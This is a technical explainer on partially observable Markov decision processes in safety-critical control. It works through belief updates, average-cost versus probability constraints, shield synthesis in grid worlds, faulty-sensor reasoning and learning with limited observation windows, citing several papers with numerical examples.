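# Partial observability in safety-critical control: how hidden state makes safe policies hard to learn and verify

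## What it means to control a system whose state is hidden

A control system is partially observable when the controller's sensors do not reveal everything that determines whether its next action is safe. An insulin pump receives glucose readings but no signal that its wearer has started eating dinner. A car's cameras show a parked van but not the child behind it. A walking robot measures its joint angles but can detect ice underfoot only after a leg slips. The controller must still choose what to do, and doing nothing can also hurt someone.

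The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and researchers in operations research (the mathematics of planning and logistics) developed it and named it. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected that work to artificial intelligence, and the definitions below follow that paper.

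### State, history and belief

The state is everything about the system and its surroundings that affects what happens next. It is Markov, which means that once the present state and action are given, information about the past would not improve a prediction of the next state. An observation is the sensor output at one moment, which may be noisy, late or incomplete. The history is the sequence of past observations and actions available to the controller. A policy is a rule for choosing an action from the information available to the controller.

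When the state is fully visible, a policy can simply map each state to an action. When it is hidden, two different states can produce the same observation but call for opposite actions, so the policy has to draw on the history. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best policy may depend on a history that grows without limit. This helps explain why exact planning is intractable in general and why designers often settle for a window of recent observations.

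A POMDP has six parts: a set of states; a set of actions; a set of possible observations; a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o after action a has led to s′; and a reward for each action in each state.

Instead of storing the whole history, the controller can keep a belief, which is the probability it gives to each possible state. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

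b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. The factor O then weights each state by how likely the new observation is in that state, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. If the model is correct, the belief contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the current state.

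A small corridor example from the 1998 paper illustrates the belief update. The corridor has four cells in a row. The third is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a move into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts with probability one third on each of the three ordinary cells. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief is 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 on cells one, two and four. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so two moves without seeing the goal have made the agent fairly sure that it is on cell four.

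Kaelbling and colleagues split the controller into an estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which maps the belief to an action. They argue that giving the policy only the most probable state, though simpler, is not sufficient in general. An agent that is lost may do best to look at a map, but the most probable state alone doesn't indicate whether the agent is lost.

### Two passages

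Suppose a controller must send a vehicle through one of two passages. A hazard is equally likely to be in the left or the right passage, and driving into it is a failure. If the controller can see the hazard, it picks the other passage and never fails. If it can't, it fails 50% of the time whichever passage it picks, and choosing at random does not lower that rate.

In each of the two states, the controller has a safe action, which is to go right if the hazard is on the left and left if it is on the right. An engineer who checked the states one at a time would find nothing wrong. But no single action is safe in both states, and a controller that cannot tell them apart has to pick one action for both. Having a safe action for each state does not guarantee an action that is safe when the state is uncertain, so a safety proof that assumes the controller observes the full state does not carry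 over to one that cannot.

Now add a sensor that points to the correct side 85% of the time, with independent errors. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds start at 1 to 1, and each reading multiplies them by 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.67, in favour of the side it indicates:

- after one reading, the odds are 5.67 to 1, and the risk of taking the other passage is 15%;
- after two readings that agree, the odds are 32 to 1, and the risk is 0.15² ÷ (0.15² + 0.85²) = 3.0%;
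- after three that agree, the odds are 182 to 1, and the risk is 0.15³ ÷ (0.15³ + 0.85³) = 0.55%.

A reading for the other side divides the odds by the same 5.67, so the risk depends only on how many more readings favor one side than the other. Four readings for the left and one for the right leave the same risk as three for the left and none for the right.

Reaching a lead of three takes about 4.2 readings on average. Each reading moves the lead towards the true side by one with probability 0.85 and away from it by one with probability 0.15, an average gain of 0.70. When the controller stops, it is three ahead on the true side in 99.45% of runs and three ahead on the wrong side in the rest, so the average final lead towards the true side is 2.97. Dividing 2.97 by 0.70 gives about 4.2. A sensor that is right 99.5% of the time reaches a risk of 0.5% with one reading. The better sensor therefore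 saves the time of about three readings, and whether that is worth its price depends on what the vehicle is doing while it waits.

### Looking is an action

In the POMDP model, every action can both change the world and gather information, and the model does not separate actions into these two types. Stopping to ask for directions also delays the robot, and driving forward may reveal a dead end when the robot crashes into it.

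Kaelbling and colleagues describe a puzzle with nearly the same structure as the two passages. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 but indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening a door at random is worth an average of (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45 points, so listening is the obvious first move. An agent that knew where the tiger was would never listen, because opening the prize door would always be better.

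Over an unlimited series of rounds, with later rewards discounted, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. The agent then has a 3.0% chance of opening the wrong door. In a single round without discounting, waiting for a lead of three is better, averaging about 5.2 points against 4.0 for a lead of two. But when the agent plays again after every door, each extra listen also postpones later rewards, so the best amount of listening depends on how much reward is lost to delay as well as on the danger.

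The best policy depends even more on the sensor. When its accuracy drops from 85% to 65%, the best policy is to wait for a lead of five. By the arithmetic above, that takes about 15 readings on average instead of 2.7, and the agent still opens the wrong door more often, 4.3% of the time.

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, make the same point for robots that must reach a goal without entering a forbidden region. A robot that is too uncertain about its position can't confirm that it has reached the goal or guarantee that it will avoid the forbidden region, so the task requires it to gather information even if the designer didn't specify this. In their hardware experiments, the robot gathers this information by detecting its collisions with walls, which it uses to locate itself on a map.

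### Three kinds of safety limit

A constraint is a safety limit on the policy. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven formulations, but three kinds of constraint matter most here.

An average-cost constraint assigns a cost to each action in each state, adds up the costs over a run, usually discounting later ones, and limits the expected total. It is popular because the sum of costs has the same form as the sum of rewards, so an algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and optimise the two together.

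A constraint on the probability of failure limits the chance that a run ever enters an unsafe state. For POMDPs, *ConstrainedZero* (2024) defines a set of failing state-action pairs, computes the probability of failure from the belief, and sets an upper bound on that probability. Wachi and colleagues describe problems with this kind of constraint as quite hard to solve directly, and most methods approximate the constraint.

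The strictest kind is a ban on any failure, which requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero.

In the two passages the vehicle can fail only once, so with a cost of 1 for hitting the hazard, the average cost equals the probability of failure. The two can differ when failures can repeat or last. One vehicle might spend a second in a forbidden zone on each of 100 trips, while another spends 100 seconds there on a single trip and none on the other 99. Both average one second per trip, but the first fails on every trip and the second on one in 100. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) objects to average-cost limits because they do not guarantee a bound on the probability of failure.

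The objection is right for costs in general, but a careful choice of cost avoids it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one, over a run of T+1 steps. Without discounting, the total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. Keeping the average total at or below zero therefore keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ, and the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number. A policy can still meet the limit on probability but break the limit on average cost, for example if it fails in a fraction δ of its runs and has two unsafe steps in each of them.

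When the state is hidden, a policy can satisfy an overall limit on expected cost and still choose an action whose expected cost, given what has been observed, exceeds that limit. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a rover choosing between two tunnels. Tunnel A offers the higher reward but has a 50% chance of rocks, which cause wheel damage with a cost of 10; tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected cost is 5, and the rover's terrain sensor is right 80% of the time. If the sensor indicates rocks in A, the believed probability of rocks rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of A to 8. The optimal policy under the average-cost constraint still sends the rover into A, because the limit applies only to the average calculated at the start. The sensor is equally likely to give a favourable or unfavourable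 reading, and the expected cost of A is 2 after a favourable one, so the average is 5. Ho, Becker and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". Their remedy is to impose the limit again after every history the policy can lead to, so that a low expected cost in some runs cannot offset a high one in others.

A total ban does not have that loophole, but it can be impossible to satisfy. It depends only on the belief support, which is the set of states that are still possible, regardless of their probabilities. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) shows how to update this set knowing only which transitions and observations can occur, which is useful when no trustworthy probabilities are available. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) uses such sets to block, at runtime, any action that could lead to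 an unsafe state.

In the two passages, though, a sensor that is right 85% of the time can indicate either side in either state, so no number of readings removes a state from the belief support. Under a total ban, the vehicle stays outside forever. A sensor that often gave no answer, but never a wrong one, would let the vehicle enter after the first answer without violating the ban. Ho and colleagues consider worst-case limits too conservative for problems with inherent uncertainty about the state, and that seems right for ordinary noisy sensors.

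### When the sensor may be stuck

All the figures so far assume that each reading errs independently of the last. Suppose instead there is a 2% chance that the sensor is stuck: it gives one fixed answer every time, left or right at random, wherever the hazard is. Suppose also that three readings in a row have pointed left. There are four ways for that to happen:

- the sensor works and the hazard is on the left: 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.85³ = 0.3009;
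- the sensor works and the hazard is on the right: 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.15³ = 0.0017;
- the sensor is stuck on "left" and the hazard is on the left: 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0050;
- the sensor is stuck on "left" and the hazard is on the right: also 0.0050.

Going right fails in the second and fourth cases, so the risk is 0.0067 ÷ 0.3126 = 2.1%, about four times the earlier figure. Further agreement soon increases the risk.

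| Readings, all in agreement | Risk if the sensor surely works | Risk with a 2% chance that it is stuck | Probability that it is stuck, given the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.55% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 0.10% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 4.7% | 9.4% |
| 20 | below 0.001% | 17% | 34% |

A working sensor errs about once in seven readings, so a long run of readings that all agree suggests a fault. The risk is lowest after four agreeing readings, then climbs back towards 50% as the run continues. It never falls to 1%, so a run of agreeing readings cannot satisfy a constraint that allows at most 1% risk at the moment of entry.

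A stuck sensor always gives the same reading, so a single reading that disagrees with the others shows that the sensor works. After that, a lead of three again means a risk of 0.55%, which makes four readings to one better evidence than five to zero. A controller held to the 1% limit should therefore wait for a disagreement. A working sensor will eventually produce one, but if the sensor is stuck, the controller will wait forever.

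The rover's loophole also exists here. A policy that enters at any lead of three fails in 0.98 × 0.55% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.5% of all runs, which satisfies a 2% limit set at the start. But in the 63% of runs where the first three readings agree, the vehicle enters with a risk of 2.1%, above the limit.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) applies the same mathematics to police line-ups. It takes the error rates of witnesses from published experiments and adds a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the probability of guilt then never reaches 95%, however many witnesses unanimously pick the suspect. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The paper cites a precedent in the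 Talmud, under which a defendant went free if all the judges condemned him.

Unlike a stuck sensor, a biased line-up in their model still produces an occasional dissent, so a single dissent makes bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also note that if a faulty test can still discriminate to some extent, confidence falls for a while and then recovers as results accumulate. A degraded sensor is therefore a smaller problem than one whose output is unrelated to the hazard.

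Repeated readings help only to the extent that their errors are independent, so taking more readings from one device cannot average away a fault that they all share. Adding a second device can reduce the risk from such a fault. Suppose the vehicle has two such sensors, each with an independent 2% chance of being stuck, and takes two readings from each. If all four agree, the risk is 0.2%, compared with 2.0% for four agreeing readings from one sensor. This tenfold reduction depends on the sensors failing independently. If a single cause, such as a loose power cable, can freeze both on the same answer, the second sensor helps much less.

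## Grid worlds with hidden hazards: proving that an agent stays safe

A program called a shield can enforce a ban on any failure without knowing any probabilities, because the ban depends only on which states are possible. Before each move, the shield removes every action that could lead to failure, immediately or later, and the agent chooses freely among the rest. Researchers have mostly tested shields for hidden states in grid worlds, small simulated maps where an agent moves from cell to cell, because a designer can write down everything that might happen in them.

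*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) gives the example of a robot that must cross a six-by-six grid from the top left corner to a flag in the bottom right. The ground is slippery, so each move carries the robot one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2, and its position sensor is noisy. The fifth cell of the top row holds an obstacle. After one move east, the robot is in the second or third cell and cannot tell which. Another move east could leave it in the third, fourth or fifth cell, so the shield removes that action. A planner without the shield can make the move and hit the obstacle.

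### Computing the shield

Looking one move ahead is not enough in general, because a robot can stand on a harmless cell from which every action risks a crash. The computation therefore has to look ahead without limit, and it does so over belief supports. Given the present support, an action and an observation, the next support contains every state that the action can reach from some state in the present support and that can produce the observation. To find the supports from which the agent can stay safe forever, a program can proceed as follows:

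1. List all supports that contain no unsafe state.
2. For each support on the list and each action, work out every support that could come next.
3. Delete a support if each of its actions could lead to a support that is not on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass deletes nothing.

The repetition matters because each deletion can leave other supports without a safe action. The remaining supports form the winning region, the largest set of supports in which the agent always has an action guaranteed to keep it inside the set. The shield allows an action only if every support that could follow is in the winning region.

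Most of this work also requires the agent to reach a goal with probability one, so the program deletes any support from which no sequence of allowed actions can lead to the goal. The shield keeps the goal reachable but does not guide the agent towards it. An agent that keeps trying all its allowed actions at random will eventually reach the goal, though there is no upper bound on how long this takes.

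The exact size of a nonzero probability doesn't matter, because an outcome with a probability of one in a million violates a total ban as much as one with a probability of one half. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* uses the fact that two beliefs with the same support are either both winning or both not winning. There are infinitely many beliefs but only finitely many supports, so the procedure above always ends.

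At the two passages, a sensor that is right 85% of the time never removes either state from the support, so the shield allows only another reading. After 20 matching readings from a sensor known to work, the risk is below one in 10¹⁵, but the shield still forbids crossing. If the specification also requires the vehicle to reach the far side, the starting support is outside the winning region. The designer then learns before the vehicle moves that the task needs a weaker constraint or a better sensor, such as the one that is sometimes silent but never wrong.

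### Why the computation is expensive

Each state is either in a support or not, so n states give 2ⁿ − 1 possible nonempty supports, or about 137 billion for 37 states. Observations reduce this number, because states that never produce the same observation cannot be in the same support. The number of supports therefore depends less on the total number of states than on how many of them look the same to the agent. In the benchmarks of *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability*, a maze with 37 states has 1.1 billion supports, and a larger version with 65 states has 2.9 × 10¹⁷. But a chase world with 4,232 states has only 110 million, because its agent can receive 2,202 different observations, compared with four in the maze.

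A fast general method is unlikely to exist. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can find the best policy over a fixed number of steps when the controller sees the state. When the state is hidden, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They also showed that when the state is hidden, a controller most likely cannot carry out the best policy efficiently, even after unlimited precomputation.

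The problem is even harder when the number of steps is unlimited. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can then determine in every case whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. They adapted an earlier result about probabilistic automata, which are machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random. Planning for an agent that observes nothing useful is much the same problem, with the agent's sequence of actions as the string.

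The stricter question of whether an agent can reach its goal with probability one and never fail is easier. It is decidable because the answer depends only on the supports. The problem is still EXPTIME-complete, a result that *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability* cites from Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2010). Every algorithm for it must therefore take exponential time on some inputs, and the policy may need exponential memory.

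In practice, programs avoid listing all the supports. The method in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability* uses a logic solver to look for policies that choose each action from the latest observation alone. It then treats every support it has solved as a new goal and searches again. In one small maze, three cells look identical, but the agent must go south from one of them and north from the other two. No policy based on the latest observation can do both. But once the solver has found a safe route from the cells to the north, the agent only has to go north and then follow that route.

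This method builds the region up from solved cases instead of trimming it down. Everything it includes is safe, but it may miss part of the largest safe region. It took 2 seconds on the 37-state maze and 30 seconds on the 65-state one. A standard model checker working directly on the supports took 6 seconds on the smaller maze and ran out of memory on the larger one.

### Learning with a shield

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error, so without protection it has to fail in order to learn what failure is. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested shields in six grid worlds with between 37 and 5,976 states:

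- in *Obstacle*, an agent crosses a maze of traps, unsure of its starting cell and of how far each move takes it;
- in *Refuel*, a rover with noisy position and battery readings must not run out of energy;
- in *Rocks*, an agent collects valuable rocks and must avoid dangerous ones that it cannot at first tell apart;
- in *Evade*, an agent with a short range of vision has to escape a faster robot;
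- in *Avoid*, it has to keep away from patrols that move at uncertain speeds;
- in *Intercept*, it has to catch a robot before the robot leaves the grid.

Computing a shield took between 2 and 167 seconds. The experiments used five learning algorithms (DQN, double DQN, PPO, a discrete version of soft actor-critic, and REINFORCE). The failure counts are for REINFORCE over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six worlds. An episode can contain at most one failure.

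| Setting | Failures during learning | Failures after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent failed in 63% of its training episodes. The proof predicts the zeros in the second row. The shield and the simulator use the same list of possible transitions, so these runs test the software but could not have exposed a mistake in the list.

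The proof does not predict how a shield affects learning, so experiments are more informative on that question. In *Obstacle*, an agent moving at random crashes after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but reaches the exit after about 47 with one. The agent is rewarded for success only at the exit, so a shield gives it far more successes to learn from. The gain is small in *Evade*, where the shield often blocks nothing. A random agent there reaches the goal about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one.

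A shield can also reduce performance. In *Refuel*, the shield sends the rover back to recharge whenever going on might leave it stranded, so the rover may need several attempts before it is lucky enough to reach the goal. When episodes are very short, an unshielded rover scores better because it takes the risk and keeps going on its first attempt. The difference disappears when episodes are longer.

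In experiments by Carr and colleagues, an agent that received its belief support as an extra input still failed to learn to act safely. In one *Obstacle* run, the support included a cell from which going south was risky. The agent valued going south at 784 points, more than any other direction, went south twice and hit a trap, which carried a penalty of 1,000 points. Even an agent that received the list of allowed actions as an input, but was free to ignore it, did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the raw observation. When the state was fully visible, REINFORCE quickly found the best policy in every world, with or without a shield, so the difficulty came mainly from the hidden state rather than the layout of the worlds.

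The last two rows of the table show results when the shield was present only at the start. In the plotted runs, it was active for the first 1,000 episodes. If the table follows the same schedule, switching it off suddenly led to failures in nearly half of the remaining 4,000. The agent had never experienced the consequences of the actions the shield removed, so it had no reason to avoid them. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield acts falls from one to zero, so the agent occasionally makes a forbidden move and receives the penalty while still protected most of the time. Some of the drop to 27 failures must come from that remaining protection, but the agent also failed only five times after learning. Carr and colleagues suggest phasing out the shield where it is too cautious and a failure would be unfortunate but not critical. Where failure is unacceptable, the shield has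 to stay because the proof covers only actions that pass through it.

### Planning with sampled beliefs

An agent can also plan as it goes, without learning a policy beforehand. Sheng and colleagues use a planner that, before each move, simulates thousands of possible futures from states sampled from its belief and picks the action with the best average result. They added a shield in two ways, one that checks only the actions available now and one that also checks every action inside the simulated futures. In ten runs of each method on each map, the unshielded planner entered unsafe states an average of 0.5 to 192 times per run, depending on the map, and the shielded planners never did.

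Checking the simulated futures usually gave better results. On a refuelling map with 470 states, it raised the average return from −262 to 905. A planner that checks only its next move can choose a move whose expected return depends on later moves that the shield will forbid.

Sampling weakens the guarantee, however, because safety then depends on the states' probabilities, which the proof had made irrelevant. The experiments began with 10,000 samples, and a state with a probability of one in a million appears in such a set only about 1% of the time. If that state is dangerous, the planner's support will usually omit it and the shield may allow a fatal action. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that sampled beliefs can miss unsafe states and claim safety only for a sufficiently large sample. Carr and colleagues avoid the problem by updating the support exactly from the model.

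### Splitting the model into parts

Because the number of supports grows exponentially with the number of states, dividing a map into pieces can greatly reduce the computation. Sheng and colleagues divide their six-by-six grid into four rooms. The model of the first room contains its nine cells and, as end points, the four cells outside it that the robot can reach in one move. Thirteen states allow at most 8,192 supports, so four such rooms allow at most about 33,000, compared with 69 billion for all 36 cells together. The computation starts in the room with the flag. Once it has found the safe supports there, the entrances to that room become goals for the neighbouring rooms, and so on back to the start. The method produced shields for a rock-collecting map with 1.2 million states, for which the computation on the whole model did not finish within an hour.

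Splitting the model can rule out safe options. In one of the paper's examples, the robot is just inside a room, with obstacles placed so that moving east or south might cause a crash. In the whole model this position is safe, because the robot can go back west through the door and try again until it overshoots to a better cell. The split model rejects the position because the second room's shield needs a guarantee that the robot can continue safely from the first room. No such guarantee exists, because the robot's next attempt may put it back in the same position.

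*Compositional shield synthesis* (2025) applies the same idea to learning agents. It divides mazes into quarters and chase worlds into 16 parts, one for each combination of the agent's quarter and its opponent's. Each part has its own shield and its own record of the possible states inside it. If the agent might be in either of two parts, both shields must allow an action.

When size means the number of states, the paper's results fall short of its claim to handle environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could. The largest model that the undivided method solved has 10,368 states, and the largest model of known size that the split method solved has 49,235, about five times as many. The program could not count the states of one still larger chase world. The reported size of its parts is 14,501 states, so 16 parts of that size would have about 232,000 in total, 22 times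 as many as the undivided method's largest model. The claim may be fair for the number of supports, which grows much faster than the number of states.

Agents with split shields also had no failures, but they learned more slowly. They succeeded in 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield, and both reached 95% afterwards. The authors chose every split by hand to suit the map's symmetry. They suggest that a program could look for weakly connected regions instead, but leave this to future work.

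### If the model is wrong

A safety proof about a model applies to the real world only if the model is accurate enough, and Carr and colleagues give two theorems on how accurate it must be. If the only requirement is to avoid failure, the model must include every transition that can really happen, and extra ones do no harm. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model needs exactly the real transitions, because the shield could otherwise rely on a route that exists only in the model.

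On the slippery grid, a designer who believes that the robot overshoots 1% of the time gets the same shield as one who knows the true figure, 20%. If the designer leaves overshooting out of the model, the shield can let the robot slide into the obstacle. Adding to the model a three-cell slide that never happens makes the shield block more moves than necessary, and may make the flag unreachable, but it cannot cause a crash.

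Both theorems also depend on a correct list of the observations that each state can produce. Suppose the vehicle at the two passages has the sensor that is sometimes silent but supposedly never wrong, and a fault makes the sensor point to the wrong side. The support then shrinks to the wrong state, and the shield allows only the passage with the hazard.

The reply answers much of the objection, because listing possible events is easier than measuring their probabilities. But someone still has to vouch that the list is complete, and tests in a simulator built from the same list cannot show that it is. A cautious designer can add every conceivable event, but each addition can enlarge the supports and remove more actions, until the agent is stuck like the vehicle outside the two passages. When nobody can write such a list, the agent has to learn its limits from experience, without this kind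 of proof.

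## Learning to respect a limit from a short window of history

An agent that learns from experience often acts on only its last few observations and actions. A glucose controller, for example, might use only the last 24 minutes of readings. Zaccaria and colleagues study such an agent when it learns without a model and must respect a safety limit. They bound both the reward it loses and the amount by which it exceeds the limit after a finite number of learning steps. To their knowledge, nobody had bounded the two together before. Earlier work on windows, such as Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025), dealt only with reward.

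The limit is on average cost. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies that cost by a discount factor γ.

### A window in place of the state

A window of length l holds the latest l + 1 observations and the l actions between them. The method treats each window as a fully visible state, so standard learning methods apply. Bayes' rule gives each window a belief, computed as if the window were the whole history. The window's cost, reward and next-observation probabilities are averages under that belief. A policy that is safe in this simplified model can be unsafe in the real system.

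The example of the two passages shows how this happens. Suppose the vehicle keeps only its last three readings and enters a passage when all three agree. In the windowed model, the risk at entry is always 0.55%, which satisfies a limit of 1%, but the real risk is 1.2% overall. If the readings are right, left, left, left, then left leads by only two readings and the risk is 3.0%, but the window contains only the three lefts. The windowed figure is correct in the 62% of runs where the first three readings agree. In the other runs, the vehicle enters after at least one disagreement, and its risk averages 2.2%.

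A vehicle that counts every reading and waits for a lead of three needs 4.2 readings on average. The windowed rule needs 4.1, so it saves almost no time, but it more than doubles the risk.

One fix is to hold the windowed policy to a stricter limit than the real one. This doesn't work with three readings, because a limit of 0.5% in the windowed model would forbid entry altogether. With four readings that must all agree, the modelled risk is 0.10% and the real risk is 0.26%, well within the 1% limit, but the wait is longer, at 6.1 readings on average.

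### How fast old information fades

To bound the error in general, Zaccaria and colleagues assume filter stability, which means that the influence of old information on the belief fades at a steady rate. They measure the difference between two beliefs as the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. They assume that adding the same action and observation to any two histories always shrinks the difference between their beliefs by at least a fixed fraction κ. After l steps, at most (1 − κ)ˡ of the original difference remains. The original difference is at most 1, so the belief from the window is within (1 − κ)ˡ of the belief from the full history.

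The bound on cost follows in three steps:

1. A belief error of (1 − κ)ˡ changes the expected cost of one step by at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ.
2. It also changes the probabilities of the next observation, by at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ in total. Future costs add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), so the combined error from one step is at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ/(1 − γ).
3. The same error can recur at every later step. Adding these errors up with discounting divides by 1 − γ again.

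The real and modelled totals therefore differ by at most

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

The same bound holds for reward. With γ = 0.9, it is 200(1 − κ)ˡ, and the largest possible total cost is 10. To bring the bound down to 0.1, (1 − κ)ˡ must be at most 0.0005. If half of the difference disappears at each step (κ = 0.5), l = 11 is enough, but if only a tenth disappears (κ = 0.1), l must be at least 73.

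Long windows require a very large table because the method stores a separate entry for each possible window. With four possible observations and four actions, there are 4¹² × 4¹¹ windows of length 11, or about 7 × 10¹³. For length 73, there are about 3 × 10⁸⁸. A neural network could share information between similar windows, but the proof covers only the version with a table.

Filter stability is most plausible when the hidden state keeps changing at random, so that old readings go out of date. It fails at the two passages, where the hazard never moves. If one vehicle has three more readings for the left than for the right, and another has only one more, the probability of the left is 99.45% for the first and 85% for the second, a difference of about 14 percentage points. After each receives one more reading for the right, the probabilities are 97% and 50%, and the difference has grown to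 47 points. A permanently stuck sensor causes the same difficulty, because evidence that it is stuck never goes out of date.

### A price on exceeding the limit

The learning algorithm turns the limit into a price, λ, on each unit of cost. It is a primal-dual method, which means that it adjusts the policy and the price in turn:

1. Start with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random and a price of zero.
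2. Estimate the long-run value of each action in each window, counting reward minus λ times cost, and estimate the policy's total cost.
3. Make high-valued actions more likely, by multiplying each action's probability by an exponential function of its value and rescaling.
4. Raise the price if the total cost is above the limit, and lower it if the cost is below, but never to less than zero or more than a fixed maximum.
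5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for K rounds.

The method requires that at least one policy can stay below the limit by some margin. The smaller this margin, the larger the penalty for exceeding the limit may have to be.

The guarantee has errors from the window, the estimates in step 2, and the limited number of rounds, K. The error from the limited number of rounds falls in proportion to 1/√K. The error from the window depends on l, and more training can't remove it. If the limit in the windowed model is set to the real limit minus δ(l), any policy that meets this stricter limit in the model also meets the real one.

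The stricter limit reduces reward, and the theory gives only a loose bound on the loss. With γ = 0.9, a window error of 0.1 and a slack of 0.5, the bound is 0.1 + 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.3) = 6.8, when the largest possible total reward is 10. Getting the bound below 0.5 takes l = 15, even with κ = 0.5. These are worst-case bounds, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

### The grid-world experiments

Zaccaria and colleagues tested the algorithm on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent starts in the middle of the left edge and must reach a goal on the opposite side, where it then stays. It observes one of five readings (safe, edge, near-hazard, unsafe or goal) rather than its position. The reading is correct with probability 0.9 and otherwise random, and a move goes as intended with probability 0.7 and otherwise in a random direction. Each step in an unsafe cell counts as 1, and the discounted total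 must not exceed 0.692. The results below are averages over the policies from 10,000 rounds, evaluated in the real grid rather than the windowed model.

| Window length l | Reward, with the limit | Cost above the limit | Reward, limit ignored | Cost above the limit, limit ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 0.682 | 0.685 | 1.158 |
| 1 | 1.885 | 0.541 | 1.889 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 0.331 | 2.901 | 0.840 |
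| 3 | 3.175 | 0.299 | 2.958 | 1.504 |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.237 | 3.534 | 0.922 |

Longer windows improved both reward and safety, but the agent exceeded the cost limit at every length, by 34% even at l = 4. A planner that knew the model and tracked the full belief earned a reward of 3.426 at a cost of 0.684, within the limit. The windowed agent earned 97% of that reward, but partly by taking more risk than the limit allows. An agent that could see its position would earn 4.162 at the same limit, so hidden state lowers even the full-belief planner's reward by about 18%.

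In these runs, the windowed model had the same limit as the real grid. Further runs at l = 3 reduced the modelled limit in steps from 0.692 to 0.336, and both real cost and reward fell. Zaccaria and colleagues chose these steps by hand. They didn't test the correction the theory prescribes, because they treated κ as unknown. At l = 4, that correction would leave a limit above zero only if κ were more than 0.76.

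No κ above zero satisfies the assumption in this grid, because there is no fixed fraction by which the difference between two beliefs always shrinks. At the start, the agent is certainly on the left edge. After a long series of "goal" readings, it is almost certainly at the goal, which it can't leave. If the same move and reading follow both histories, the two beliefs still barely overlap, and a longer series of "goal" readings makes the overlap arbitrarily small. Longer windows helped anyway, which suggests that the assumption is stricter than necessary in practice, but the experiments don't test the bound.

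The experiments also provide little evidence about learning without a model. The main runs computed step 2 exactly, which requires the model. A second set estimated the values from experience, using 64 runs of 100 steps in each round, or 64 million steps over 10,000 rounds. Using estimates generally made both reward and safety worse. Nothing protected the agent from unsafe cells while it learned.

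Most runs also used larger policy updates than the theorem allows. In an example with 1,000 rounds, the theorem's steps were roughly 400 to 3,000 times smaller. With those steps, the agent exceeded the limit by less, but its reward improved much more slowly.

### What an average limit permits

Even a policy that meets the limit exactly can use the loophole that sent the rover into a tunnel that was probably rocky. Suppose that 2% of histories lead to a place where a shortcut offers a high reward and a 50% chance of failure, and a safe detour is also available. A policy that takes the shortcut there and is safe everywhere else fails in 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of runs, which meets a 1% limit. Applying the same penalty to every failure does not prevent this, because the shortcut is worth taking whenever its extra reward exceeds half the penalty.

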